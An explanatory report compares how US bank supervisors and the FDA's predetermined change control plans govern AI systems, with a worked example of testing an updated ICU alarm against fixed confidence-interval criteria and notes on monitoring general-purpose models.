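The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that predicts defaults. A bank has to use its own risk management practices to work out suitable controls for a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their loans.

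In April the three agencies said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. Such a request doesn't impose new rules (The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). State regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, have moved towards inspections. In September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

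The OCC followed in November with a framework for its own examiners. Like NIST's new draft, it uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by what a system could do and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

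The framework also notes that generative models are harder to validate. Banks may adapt their checks to systems that give varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Monitoring may cover rare, serious failures as well as average performance. However, the framework sets no new expectations, so a bank can learn from it what an examiner might ask but not what answer would be sufficient.

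### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer may need a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI devices, because manufacturers want to retrain their models as they collect more data. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews along with the original device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

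The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts. The first lists the planned changes. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and sets the criteria for passing in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The current edition is dated August 2025.

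One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm for intensive care. Its software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. With invented numbers, the change could go like this:

1. The original alarm catches 90 per cent of emergencies. The plan allows an update if false alarms fall significantly and the new model's catch rate is no more than 2 percentage points below the original's. The whole 95 per cent confidence interval must therefore be above 88.
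2. The FDA reviews the plan and authorises it with the device.
3. The manufacturer collects new data, keeps the test cases separate from the training cases, and retrains the model.
4. The new model gives significantly fewer false alarms and catches 1,792 of 2,000 emergencies, or 89.6 per cent. The interval is 88.2 to 90.9 per cent, so it passes.
5. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells hospitals, records the change and releases the update.

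With only 500 emergencies in the test, the same catch rate would have an interval of 86.6 to 92.0 per cent, and the update would fail. This gives the manufacturer a reason to collect enough cases.

Comparing each update with the *original* device keeps small losses from adding up. If each update only had to come within 2 points of the previous version, five updates could all pass while lowering the catch rate from 90 to 80 per cent.

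The FDA also describes what happens when a manufacturer departs from its plan. If the retrained alarm turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan had no method for testing predictions. A company also needs a new submission if it retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the agreed way of establishing the right answer). This requirement is sensible, given how much the measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis tool depended on the definition of sepsis.

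### Measuring devices in hospitals

The new alarm may pass the test but work less well on a real ward. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider, among other things, how they will detect worse performance in particular groups of patients, how they will track misdiagnoses that don't count as adverse events, and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. The FDA also asks whether they have a plan to monitor real-world performance beyond the general controls that apply to devices, but a manufacturer without one can argue that it isn't necessary.

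In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices in real use, including which measures and data sources to use and what should trigger a response. The request imposes no duties on manufacturers or hospitals.

The change control guidance is written for manufacturers and FDA staff, but hospitals have much of the evidence. The alarm's log records only when it sounded, so a hospital could usefully check patients' records for emergencies the alarm missed. It could also measure how often nurses respond to the alarm, since a nurse who hears 20 false alarms a shift may ignore the next real one.

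Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want hospitals to check the safety of AI in clinical work. They think waiting for complaints or serious incidents is unlikely to be enough for generative AI, and would ideally extend monitoring to patients' health outcomes.

### What each regime adds

| | Bank supervisors | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests before use | Developers, then validators | Manufacturer |
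| Who sets the pass mark | The bank | Manufacturer, with FDA review |
| Who checks a planned change | Validators, if the change is material | Manufacturer, using the agreed tests |
| Who has the outcomes | The bank | Mostly hospitals |

The two regimes have nearly opposite weaknesses. A bank's validators can challenge each result, but the bank sets its own limits and could relax them when a profitable model falls short. An FDA plan sets the pass mark for a device change before anyone sees the results, but the manufacturer runs the test and decides whether the change passed. The FDA doesn't intend to review those changes again in later submissions, though it still needs to know how the current device performs.

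A recruitment vendor and an employer could combine both safeguards by agreeing in advance on the tests for a new version of the tool and having someone outside the development team run them on fresh CVs. This would cost more than either safeguard alone, but it would stop the vendor from moving the pass mark or choosing favourable cases.

This approach would work less well if the new version used a different language model. The alarm's manufacturer can list the main things that might go wrong because it changes one model for one purpose, but the vendor can't do that for a new general-purpose model. The vendor also doesn't control the retraining, so it can't promise an employer or a regulator how the model's developer will do it. It can ask the developer to keep a version fixed and give notice of changes, which would at least give the validator time to work.

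The other difficulty is that general-purpose models have many uses. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that an older model might find lung cancer on a scan but couldn't also summarise a conversation, so evaluators could test its single task. For general-purpose models, they propose choosing the most important "user journeys" and testing each for accuracy, safety and usefulness. One example is a doctor using AI to draft a discharge summary, where a missed allergy could be dangerous. This makes testing manageable but leaves the other uses untested.

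Bank validation also relies on recorded outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays or defaults. If a chatbot gives a customer bad mortgage advice, the customer may go elsewhere without telling the bank, which then has no outcome to compare with the advice.
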